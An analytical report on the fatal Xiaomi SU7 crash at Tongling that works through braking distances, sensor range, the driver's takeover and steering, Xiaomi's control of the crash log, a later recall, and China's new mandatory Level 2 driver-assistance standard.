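At 116 km/h (32.2 m/s), a car covers 32 m during one second of reaction time. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes another 65 m. A driver who reacts after one second therefore needs about 97 m to stop.

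At constant speed, the car would cover 64 m in two seconds, 33 m less than it needed to stop, and 129 m in four seconds, 32 m more than it needed. Stopping in time would have taken almost exactly three seconds' warning, so we can't tell from the log whether perfect braking could have prevented the crash.

The real distances were somewhat shorter because the car was already slowing down. The table is based on a steady slowdown from 116 to 97 km/h and shows what braking at 8 m/s² over the same distance would have achieved.

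| Time from warning to impact | Distance to the barrier at the warning | Driver brakes hard after one second | Car brakes hard at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | Hits at 89 km/h | Hits at 34 km/h |
| 3 s | 89 m | Hits at 42 km/h | Stops |
| 4 s | 118 m | Stops | Stops |

A lower impact speed could have mattered a lot. KrASIA reports that the SU7 earned the top rating in a 2024 crash test at 64 km/h, in which a quarter of its front hit a barrier. At 97 km/h, a car has 2.3 times as much energy to absorb. Hard braking might have made the crash survivable if the driver had three seconds, but it would have made little difference if the driver had only two.

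The last column shows how much the car could have gained by braking hard without waiting for the driver. An expert quoted by KrASIA similarly estimates that automatic emergency braking should be able to cut the speed to 30 or 40 km/h if it detects an obstacle within 100 m. But Xiaomi said that this function reacts only to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, and ignores obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones and animals, according to a separate article on Wenxuecity (2025). The function works at 8 to 135 km/h, so the car was not going too fast for it to work.

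Navigate on Autopilot detected the obstacle and began to slow down, but the published log doesn't show how hard it braked. UN Regulation 157 would require a Level 3 car to be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself.

The warning probably came late because of the car's sensors. This version of the SU7 had cameras and a radar but no lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An industry insider told KrASIA that such systems can detect objects up to about 100 m away but become much less reliable beyond 60 m. At 116 km/h, a car covers 60 m in 1.9 seconds and 100 m in 3.1 seconds. Even if the system had detected the obstacle at 100 m, the driver would have had barely enough room to stop.

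An investor quoted in *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash* (Huang, 2025) assumed a sensor range of 200 m and blamed Xiaomi's software for reacting too late. Nobody has published the sensor data that would show whether it did.

### A prompt response, but too late and too weak

The steering and braking logged at 22:44:25 are far above the usual experimental thresholds, so the driver had taken over by then. The takeover therefore took under two seconds, slightly less than the average of 2.10 seconds for BMW simulator drivers who had five seconds to respond.

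TechNode says drivers take an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to an imminent alert, a figure it attributes to NHTSA. A driver who took that long would have hit the barrier at about 65 km/h even with four seconds' warning and hard braking. The Tongling driver may have been faster because the barrier was already in view. The log doesn't show where the driver was looking, so the driver may have responded to the barrier rather than the warning.

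The driver braked weakly, pressing the pedal to 31 and then 38 percent of its travel. Hard braking typically takes about 60 percent, according to KrASIA. But the driver turned the steering wheel 22 degrees, which is a lot at 116 km/h. If the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees of the steering wheel and the axles are three metres apart, geometry alone gives a sideways acceleration of about 9 m/s², near the limit of the tyres' grip. The real figure would be lower because the tyres and suspension flex, but an engineer told KrASIA that such a movement could easily cause a skid.

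With only two seconds' warning, braking could not have prevented the crash, so it is too simple to criticise the driver for steering instead. Moving the car two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds, and braking harder would have left the tyres less grip for steering. Because traffic in China drives on the right, the diversion onto the opposite side led left, which is the way the driver steered. Photographs show that the barrier struck the front passenger side, and an expert concluded that the car had almost cleared it.

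The driver responded quickly at first but then manoeuvred inadequately, much as drivers did in simulators when they had very little time. We can't tell from one crash what part the automation played, because nobody knows how this driver would have approached the diversion in manual control.

According to Wenxuecity, the driver's mother asked who could react within two seconds. Hardly anyone could have stopped the car in that time. But a Level 2 driver shouldn't need a warning, so it matters more how far away the roadworks were visible. That depends on the signs, the lighting and the layout of the barriers that night, and no investigator has published an assessment of them.

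### What outsiders have confirmed

The timeline depends on Xiaomi's account, unlike the deaths, the location and the damage to the car. Xiaomi sent a team to Tongling on 30 March to help the police recover the data and handed over the logs the next day, according to Shen in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. Huang reported on 2 April that the company had not yet examined the wreck.

A critic quoted in the second Wenxuecity article objected that no independent body holds such data, so the carmaker is both player and referee. The log may still be accurate. The car's owner, whose fiancée died in the crash, was sceptical of Xiaomi's statement but confirmed the company had called at the time it gave. This supports the log's general timing but can't verify the two or three seconds that matter most.

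Tongling set up a special investigation team, which appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. 新浪汽车's *雷军再发汽车“安全”宣言* (2026), a report on a speech by Xiaomi's chairman that October, mentions the crash but no official conclusion. Some articles still treat the cause as settled. Ge's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* (2025) attributes the crash to improper use by the driver but cites no investigation.

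In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise or respond to extreme situations, according to the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025). The recall shows that the system had a weakness of the kind suspected in the Tongling crash, but the OECD's summary doesn't link the two, so it doesn't establish what caused the crash.

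### China's rules for Level 2

China announced a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Government work on it began in 2024, before the crash, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The crash added to the pressure for stricter rules.

The standard will affect most new cars in China, because about 70 percent of those sold in 2026 have Level 2 assistance (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). The standard covers single-lane systems, systems that can change lanes, and systems that follow a route, like the one in the SU7. Manufacturers will have to pass track tests, road tests and a document review.

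The details most relevant to Tongling are in the drafts. The April 2026 version required cars to detect when drivers took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and to block the system temporarily if the driver kept ignoring warnings. The September 2025 draft set that block at 30 minutes or more. Carmakers also had to train drivers before they could use the system. According to SESEC's *China Proposes Tougher L2 Safety Rules and Globalizes L3 Data Recording Standard*, the April draft was stricter than UN rules for Level 2 because it allowed no exceptions to hands-on monitoring.

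Blocking drivers from using the system after they ignore warnings might not have helped at Tongling. The published log contains one distraction alert and one request to hold the wheel in 17 minutes, and the driver seems to have complied with the request. Two other parts of the April draft are more relevant to the crash: its tests in roadworks and its requirement that cars record data to help investigators reconstruct a crash. If the recorder stored times in fractions of a second, the data would show whether the driver had two seconds or four.

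These requirements may take years to reach every new car. The April draft gave newly approved models 13 months to comply after the standard took effect and existing models 25 months, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. If the final version keeps this schedule, existing models will have until February 2029.

According to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026), the April draft left responsibility for driving with the driver, and Xiaomi and Tesla were among the many companies that helped write it. TechNode reports that the final text of China's separate standard for Level 3 and Level 4 is now also public and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

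A clearer division of responsibility or a better data recorder would not have stopped the SU7. According to EVMagz, a Chinese standard requires automatic emergency braking to work at speeds from 10 to 80 km/h. The SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h, above that range.
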